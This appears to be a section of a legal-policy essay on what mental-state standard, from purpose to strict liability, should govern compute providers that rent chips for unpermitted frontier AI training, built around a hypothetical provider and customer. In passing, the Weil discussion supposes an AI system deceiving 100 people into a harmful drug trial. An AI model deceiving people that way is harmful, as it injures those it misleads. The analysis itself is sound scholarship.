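Section 230, a 1996 statute, shields websites from most claims over what other people post. In 2018, the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA) removed part of that protection and created a new crime of running a website with intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The maximum sentence is 10 years, or 25 if the operator promotes the prostitution of five or more people or acts "in reckless disregard" of the fact that the conduct contributed to sex trafficking.

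Prosecutors must therefore prove that the operator intended to promote prostitution, and only then does recklessness about trafficking increase the sentence. In practice, most civil plaintiffs under FOSTA must prove knowledge. Trafficking victims can generally sue a business that benefited from a venture it "should have known" was trafficking, but in *Doe v. Reddit* (2022) the Ninth Circuit held that a victim suing a website under FOSTA must show that the website itself knowingly took part.

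Many sites reacted as if the standard were much lower. Craigslist closed its personals section in March 2018, before the President signed the bill, saying it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. Reddit banned several forums the same week, and some smaller escort and dating sites shut down or blocked American visitors. The personals earned Craigslist little, so closing them cost far less than a lawsuit would have.

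Prosecutors, by contrast, hardly used the law. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021) counted at least 11 federal cases against operators of commercial sex sites between 2014 and 2020, only one of which, in June 2020, used the new offence. Officials said the offence was still new and that other statutes, including racketeering and money laundering laws, had worked well. By March 2021, no court had awarded a victim damages or restitution under the new section. In Filter's *Federal Watchdog*, Gretta Goodwin, a GAO director, said it might be too early to call the law useless after three years.

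GAO also found that sites had moved their servers and domain names abroad, mostly to Europe, and that the market had split among many competitors. This made it harder for investigators to gather tips and evidence. The FBI had been familiar with the largest site, Backpage, which generally answered legal requests for information. But federal agents had seized Backpage five days before FOSTA became law, so GAO could not separate the effects of the two events.

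Studies of the effects on sex workers have the same problem. Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf surveyed 98 people who sold sex online and reported in 2020 that about 72 per cent had become less financially secure and about a third had faced more violence from clients. The respondents volunteered, so they may not be typical. An earlier study by Scott Cunningham, Gregory DeAngelo and John Tripp compared American cities before and after Craigslist opened its erotic services section there. They estimated that the section had reduced murders of women by 10 to 17 per cent, perhaps because online advertising let sex workers move indoors and screen clients. If that is right, closing such sites could lead to more deaths, but the estimate is uncertain because few women are murdered in any one city.

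In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld FOSTA by reading "promote or facilitate" narrowly, as requiring something like aiding and abetting. The ruling gave websites some of the clarity they had lacked in 2018, when Craigslist closed its personals section after Congress passed the law.

A compute provider's reaction would depend on how much it stood to lose by dropping a customer. A hyperscaler could drop small AI developers as easily as Craigslist dropped its personals, even under a law that punished only purposeful assistance, if its lawyers found the wording unclear. Harbor could not give up Aster, which brought in half its revenue, and might keep serving it under a much stricter law.

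A website can read its users' advertisements, while a compute provider normally cannot see its customers' data or models. Moving abroad would also be harder for a developer that needs tens of thousands of chips than for a website that needs a few servers. But if a refused customer found a foreign provider, American investigators would lose the billing records and chip readings that Harbor could have given them.

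## Should recklessness or negligence be enough?

The rules for banks, drug distributors and websites changed how companies behaved, but an effective rule can still punish people who don't deserve it. A legislature choosing a standard for compute providers has to decide what it could fairly blame Harbor and its staff for, as well as what would make them check Aster.

### Leaving neutral suppliers alone

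People who would punish only those who intend to help a crime think that a business selling an ordinary service should not have to police its customers. *Reckless Complicity* (Kadish, 1997) quotes examples that worried the drafters of the Model Penal Code: a landlord who knows that a tenant will open a brothel, a telephone company that knows a bookmaker uses one of its lines, and an employee who processes a shipment he knows is illegal. All of them are doing their normal work on the usual terms. If knowledge were enough for guilt, the employee would have to disobey the boss or become a criminal.

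Another reason against a lower standard is that perhaps fewer than ten companies can host the largest training runs. If each had to refuse customers it believed were breaking the law, a few sales departments would decide who may build advanced AI. A permit office can make those decisions with trained examiners and a right of appeal. The Supreme Court showed a similar reluctance to make companies police their customers in *Cox*, when it refused to hold an internet provider liable for infringement it knew about.

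A purpose standard excuses even people who know exactly what they are helping with. In *People v. Beeman* (1984), which Kadish recounts, there was evidence that a man described the layout and contents of his sister-in-law's home to two men he knew were planning to burgle it. The trial judge told the jury that this knowledge was enough. California's highest court reversed the conviction because prosecutors also had to prove that he meant to help. Harbor's account manager, who hears over lunch that Aster has no permit, would benefit from the same rule.

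Defenders of the purpose standard can reply that the government can stop the run another way, by ordering Harbor to switch off the chips and making it an offence to disobey. Harbor then never has to judge its customer. But the government can give that order only after it finds out about Aster, and the account manager who could report Aster risks nothing by staying silent.

### Fair warning before prison

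A knowledge standard gives people a clear choice before they face severe punishment. A manager who knows that the permit is missing can refuse to sign and has no excuse for signing, but one who only has doubts may have them about many customers, most of whom are doing nothing wrong.

Federal courts start from a similar idea when they read criminal statutes. The presumption that protected the rifle owner in *Staples* also decided three later cases. In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), a man had posted violent lyrics about his estranged wife on Facebook. The statute did not mention a mental state, and the jury convicted him after hearing that it only had to find that a reasonable person would see the posts as threats. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because a reasonable-person test is a standard for civil suits. It did not decide whether recklessness would have been enough.

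In *Rehaif v. United States* (2019), a foreign student lost his right to stay in the country after his university dismissed him, and then fired guns at a shooting range. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew he belonged to a group that may not possess guns. *Ruan v. United States* (2022) concerned doctors who had prescribed opioids outside normal medical practice. The law forbids anyone to distribute these drugs "knowingly or intentionally", except as authorised. The Court held that once a doctor produces evidence of being authorised to prescribe, prosecutors must prove that the doctor knew the prescriptions were unauthorised or intended them to be.

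*Ruan* is the closest of the three to Harbor's situation, because the lack of authorisation makes prescribing a crime, just as the lack of a permit makes Aster's run a crime. If Congress made it an offence "knowingly" to supply chips for an unauthorised run, courts would probably require proof that Harbor knew Aster had no permit.

Congress can choose a lower standard if it says so clearly, because the presumption is a rule for interpreting statutes. The Volokh Conspiracy points out that the justices' reading of the statute in *Elonis* let them avoid the constitutional question. They reached that question in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023, reproduced on FindLaw). Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages, some of them menacing, to a singer he had never met, and made new accounts whenever she blocked him. Colorado convicted him without proving that he was aware anyone could find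 the messages threatening.

The Court held that this violated the First Amendment, because people unsure what the law forbids may keep quiet even when their speech would be lawful. But it required only recklessness, reasoning that a higher standard would protect too many real threats. Justices Sotomayor and Gorsuch agreed that recklessness was enough for stalking of this kind, but would not have extended that ruling to every threat. Justices Barrett and Thomas dissented.

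The free-speech argument in *Counterman* resembles the case for protecting compute providers, since a provider afraid of prosecution may refuse lawful customers. But renting out chips is a commercial service, and providers would struggle to persuade a court that it is speech. If the Constitution allows recklessness as the standard for threats, it is unlikely to require knowledge for chip rental.

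The main weakness of a knowledge standard is that it rewards providers for not checking their customers. In the model of a thousand customers, a provider facing this standard was $65 million better off checking nobody. The doctrine of willful blindness only partly solves this problem, because it applies only when staff already believe that the fact is highly probable. The usual solution is to keep knowledge as the standard for prison and add a separate duty to ask.

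### Kadish on reckless help

Someone whose recklessness kills a person commits manslaughter, but someone who recklessly helps another person kill is usually not an accomplice. Kadish finds three considerations behind this rule.

The first is that an accomplice shares the main offender's guilt and so should be about as blameworthy. Suppose a man wants some papers fetched from his employer's safe and tells a career burglar the combination, aware that the burglar may return to steal. If the burglar does, the man has recklessly risked his employer's property, but he never intended a theft. Kadish would therefore allow reckless complicity only where the main crime can itself be committed recklessly. A father who lends his car to a son he knows to be a wild and inept driver could then be guilty of manslaughter if the son kills someone. The English scholar Glanville Williams objected that such a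 father is reckless in handing over the keys, not in driving. Kadish answers that accomplices never perform the forbidden act themselves, and that the father knowingly took the same risk with other people's lives. Moriarty still sees significant problems in convicting someone who recklessly helps another person commit a reckless offence.

Under this limit, Harbor's liability depends on how Aster's offence is worded. If the law punishes a developer that recklessly trains without a permit, Harbor's manager has a matching state of mind, because he accepted a one-in-three chance that the permit was missing. If the law punishes only developers that know they have no permit, his state of mind does not match, and the legislature would need a separate crime with a lower penalty. Kadish treats New York's criminal facilitation law as a possible model if courts read "believing it probable" as recklessness.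 The phrase's ordinary meaning would exclude Harbor's manager.

The second consideration is that people need to do business without worrying about what others might do. Williams found it absurd that a taxi driver could become a criminal by suspecting that his passenger was on the way to commit a crime. Kadish replies that recklessness under the Code requires far more than a suspicion, and that the same vagueness already exists in the law against recklessly causing harm. A legislature could also limit the offence to serious crimes and to help that makes a substantial difference. That limit would exclude showing an arsonist how to fasten a seat belt but cover supplying 50,000 linked chips to Aster, which cannot train without them and has few other places to get them.

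The third is the belief that adults answer for their own choices and not for other people's. Kadish thinks this is the real reason for the rule. He does not find it rationally convincing, but warns that law cannot stray too far from such beliefs without losing public support. The belief is strongest as a defence of private life, where people would otherwise have to supervise their friends and relations. It offers much less protection to a company that assigns an analyst to investigate a customer and then ignores the findings.

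Kadish thinks American law already uses criminal punishment too much, so he prefers narrow statutes to a general crime of reckless complicity. These statutes would cover situations where the case for punishment is compelling, such as child abuse. An offence confined to renting out chips for training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP would be narrow, covering perhaps a few dozen contracts a year. Whether the case for it is compelling depends largely on how the law should treat a small chance of an enormous harm.

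### A small chance of a million deaths

The Code already makes it a crime to risk a catastrophe recklessly, for instance with explosives, even if nobody is hurt. As Kadish notes, the Code has no equivalent crime for someone who brings about the same risk through another person's actions. A catastrophe is also less likely when it depends on several people. Aster has to build a dangerous model, a gang has to get hold of it, and the gang's attack has to succeed.

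People who favour a recklessness standard for compute providers can answer that the size of the harm makes up for its low probability. Suppose Harbor's manager thinks there is a 1-in-100,000 chance that Aster's model will help someone kill a million people. That is ten expected deaths, the same as a 1-in-10 chance of killing a hundred people, which nearly all jurors would readily call a substantial risk.

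The problem is that this argument may apply to every customer. If the manager thinks any very large run has a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing a million people, then renting to a careful developer with a permit also means ten expected deaths, and hosting twenty such runs a year means two hundred. If the true chance is 1 in 100 million, each run means 0.01 expected deaths. Nobody has the data to choose between these figures. A manager's guilt could then depend on which expert the jury believed, and the jury would hear the experts only after a disaster had made the higher figure look right.

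The argument is limited because taking a risk is reckless only if the risk is also unjustifiable. Most large training runs produce useful models. If the permit office has reviewed and approved Aster's plans, the public has in effect accepted the remaining risk, and a provider that relies on the approval has a good reason to go ahead.

This suggests judging Harbor by the risk that this particular customer adds, and by how easily Harbor could have found out more. In the model of a thousand customers, a customer with a red flag was 36 times as likely to be dangerous as one without. Harbor can do little about the background risk except leave the business, but it can resolve most of its doubt about Aster's permit by writing to the permit office. A manager who could settle the question with a single message has no good reason to accept a one-in-three chance that the permit is missing. On this reading,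 ignoring a specific warning about a customer can be reckless, though renting out a large cluster isn't reckless in itself.

Checking does not resolve every warning. Harbor may pay for an investigation of Aster's owners and still not learn who they are. The gravity of the harm then matters again, and a provider cannot know in advance how much risk a jury would accept. A legislature could remove this uncertainty by requiring the provider to keep the chips off until a regulator decides.

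### Harbor never thinks to ask

In the negligence version of the case, no one at Harbor thinks about a permit, though a reasonable provider would have asked about one. Harbor does as much to make the run possible as it does in the recklessness version. The best argument for including negligence is that, if recklessness is the minimum, Harbor is not liable and ends up better off than a competitor whose analyst noticed the problem and wrote it down.

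People have long disputed whether criminal law should punish someone for failing to notice something. Some philosophers hold that a person unaware of a risk has made no choice that deserves punishment. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered that we can fairly blame people who had the ability and the opportunity to take care and did not use them. *Opaque Recklessness (2001)* describes people in between, who know that they are doing something risky but don't think through why. It considers them culpable, and capable of being deterred, because they know enough to stop. For example, a Harbor salesperson might feel uneasy about Aster's hidden owners without working out that the run could be illegal.

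The dispute matters less for a company than for a person. People cannot always control what comes to mind, but a company decides how many staff review large orders, which questions go on the order form and whether the billing team talks to the security team. If nobody at Harbor thinks about a permit, that is partly the result of its managers' decisions. It is therefore easier to justify fining a careless company than imprisoning a forgetful salesperson.

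Negligence also requires a standard of care, and chip rental barely has one, so providers have to guess what a jury will expect. Courts have sometimes set a standard anyway. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm that radio weather reports would have warned them about. Few owners then equipped their tugs with radios, but Judge Learned Hand held these owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a necessary precaution.

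Judges have been more reluctant to require precautions against customers. Ramakrishnan quotes the *Restatement*, which reports that courts have not required car dealers to check that buyers have valid driving licences. A training permit is much like a driving licence, so Harbor's lawyers would surely cite those rulings. The victims' lawyers would point out that a dealer sells to thousands of people and loses control of each car, while Harbor has one customer of this size and keeps the chips. A statute listing the required checks would settle the argument and give providers notice of their duties.

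### Strict liability for companies that cannot see the model

*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, would make developers pay for catastrophes even if they had been careful. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP that cause at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or major disruption to critical infrastructure. Its supporters compare developing such models to blasting or storing explosives, for which courts already impose strict liability. They also argue that victims cannot prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. The bill exempts infrastructure providers but leaves existing negligence law in place, so victims of the blackout could still sue Harbor for carelessness.

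Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, makes an economic case for strict liability. Developers put other people at risk without bearing the cost, and strict liability would make them bear it. It would also reward developers for inventing better precautions, whereas negligence only requires them to adopt established ones. Some disasters would be too large for any company to pay for, so Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages after near misses. Suppose an AI system deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial and each suffers $100,000 of harm. If a jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $2 billion, so each victim would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

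Ramakrishnan defends negligence partly because developers capture only part of the benefit of general-purpose models, so making them pay for all the harm would discourage worthwhile uses such as medical diagnosis. Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability can fail where the stakes are highest. A developer with less than $1 trillion might have to choose between a release with a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage and a more profitable one with a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, it would lose everything in either disaster, so it would pick the more profitable release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer took reasonable care. Weil would address developers' limited assets partly by requiring insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

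Neither argument is mainly about compute providers. Van der Merwe and colleagues, whose article Ramakrishnan co-wrote, leave them to future work. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, comes closest to including them, suggesting that strict liability might make a hosting provider and a model's user jointly responsible for harm. Porcaro is discussing incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems, so the host is running a finished model, while Harbor supplies chips to train one.

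Most of the reasons for strict liability weaken when applied to Harbor:

- **Better precautions.** A developer can retrain a model, test it or restrict who uses it. Harbor can mostly only refuse customers or charge them more, so strict liability would give it little reason to invent anything.
- **Hidden evidence.** The facts about the model are hidden from Harbor as well as from the victims. The facts about Harbor's own conduct are in its contracts and emails, which victims can demand in a lawsuit.
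- **Control.** According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts usually refuse to impose strict liability on manufacturers of dangerous objects once these have left their possession. Harbor never gives up the chips, but the finished model, which does the damage, leaves with Aster.

One reason does carry over, which is that Aster may be bankrupt while a large cloud company can pay. But a legislature could help victims without making the provider pay for everything. It could forbid Harbor to switch on the chips until Aster shows proof of insurance. Harbor can check that proof without seeing the model.

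Weil also contends, in a later paper, that negligence covers only how carefully someone does something, not the decision to do it at all. Harbor's main decision is whether to rent to Aster, so on this view a careful rental to the wrong customer would never be negligent. Ramakrishnan replies that courts do find carelessness in the decision itself. Pennsylvania's highest court, for example, held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows is too harmful for anyone to take. A jury could similarly find that no reasonable provider would have rented 50,000 chips to Aster.

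Other scholars doubt that one standard suits all AI harms. In *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), Abraham and Sharkey would use negligence for some harms and strict liability or special legislation for others. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) opposes applying strict liability in every case.

### Companies and the people who work for them

Holding Harbor and its staff to the same standard would discourage staff from recording risks. In the recklessness version, the analyst understands the risk better than anyone else but has the least power over the contract. If it were a crime to keep working on the account while aware of the risk, the analyst would be safest never writing the note. An offence of reckless supply should therefore apply to whoever approves the rental or keeps it going, and protect employees who report their doubts to a superior.

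Executives raise a different problem, because they can arrange not to hear about doubts. Under two Supreme Court cases, prosecutors can hold executives criminally liable for food and drug violations without proving knowledge. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Court upheld the conviction of the president of a national supermarket chain whose Baltimore warehouse had rats, because he had the authority to prevent the violation and had not done so. He was fined $50 on each of five counts. The rule dates from *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and allows a defence for officers who were powerless to prevent the violation. Such cases traditionally carry light penalties, so they are a weak precedent for sending a cloud executive to prison for years.

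In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026) would punish the company, using a British offence that came into force in 2025 as the model. Under that offence, a large organisation is guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud to benefit it, unless the organisation proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Slabe would extend this structure to companies that develop and deploy AI systems. Prosecutors would have to prove that the system caused serious harm, and the company would then have to prove that it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe calls this a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed, and rejects strict criminal liability because convicting a company that did everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction expresses.

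A failure-to-prevent offence fits compute providers less well. A company chooses and directs the people who act on its behalf, so it is fair to expect it to supervise them. But Aster acts for itself, and Harbor has no say in its plans and gains nothing from the missing permit beyond the rent. Reversing the burden of proof would also be harsh when nobody has defined reasonable procedures for chip rental. It would be easier to defend if there were a published list of checks, because Harbor holds the records that show whether it ran them.

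Under American law, if Harbor's rules forbid renting to a customer with an unanswered question about a permit, and the manager signs anyway to earn a bonus, Harbor is usually still guilty of whatever crime the manager commits. For a recklessness offence, a legislature might prefer to hold only the manager liable if Harbor had a working compliance system and the manager evaded it.

### Penalties that rise with blame

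American money-laundering law already combines several standards. Bankers who knowingly take part in laundering can go to prison, and negligent failures to report can bring small fines. A legislature could do something similar for compute providers. The scheme below is one possibility, applied to the five versions of the Harbor case.

| What happens at Harbor | Penalty for Harbor | Penalty for staff |
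|---|---|---|
| The chief executive speeds up the run to help Aster avoid the permit office | Serious crime; fine larger than the contract | Long prison sentence |
| The manager signs, or keeps the chips on, knowing that there is no permit | Serious crime; fine larger than the contract | Prison |
| The manager signs despite an unresolved red flag | Lesser crime; fine based on the rent | Fine or short sentence for the manager who decided |
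| Nobody carries out the required checks | Civil fine for each skipped check | None |
| Aster's forged permit survives every check | None, under the safe harbour | None |

The advantage of this arrangement is that the duty to check makes it harder to stay in the less serious categories. If Harbor never asks about the permit, it pays a fine. If it asks and gets no answer, signing anyway is the lesser crime, because Harbor has left a red flag unresolved. If the permit office replies that there is no permit, signing is the serious crime. Each step leaves a document, so prosecutors rely less on guessing what the manager was thinking.

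A legislature could also treat help with graver crimes more severely, following New York and the judges in *Lauria*. Renting to a customer that the provider believes is planning a biological attack would then carry far more prison time than renting to one that has failed to apply for a permit.

Jurors may not reliably separate the serious crime from the lesser one, because participants in the experiments on mental states often convicted a reckless person of a crime that required knowledge. A lesser offence should reduce such mistakes by giving jurors an alternative to acquitting or convicting of the serious crime. Prosecutors could also use it to pressure companies into pleading guilty. A specialised provider that could lose its lenders after a felony charge might admit to the lesser crime even if it had a good defence.

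The safe harbour should cover only the fines and the lesser crime, and it should end when the provider knows that the permit is missing. As in *Direct Sales*, having the right paperwork should not protect a provider that has learned the truth some other way.

It is harder to decide whether complying with a list of requirements should also protect a provider from lawsuits, because that protection would give providers certainty but no reason to do more than the list requires. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts normally treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability for negligence, so providers would get this protection only if the statute said so. A compromise is to bar negligence suits only against providers that made their customers carry insurance, so that victims would have someone to claim from.

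A permit-based scheme also misses some dangerous runs. Suppose Harbor's staff suspect, but do not know, that a customer is training a small model for a biological attack. The run needs no permit, so none of the penalties in the table would apply. A legislature could extend the lesser crime to providers who disregard such a suspicion, but it would then have to define the danger they disregarded, because there would be no missing permit to use as a substitute.
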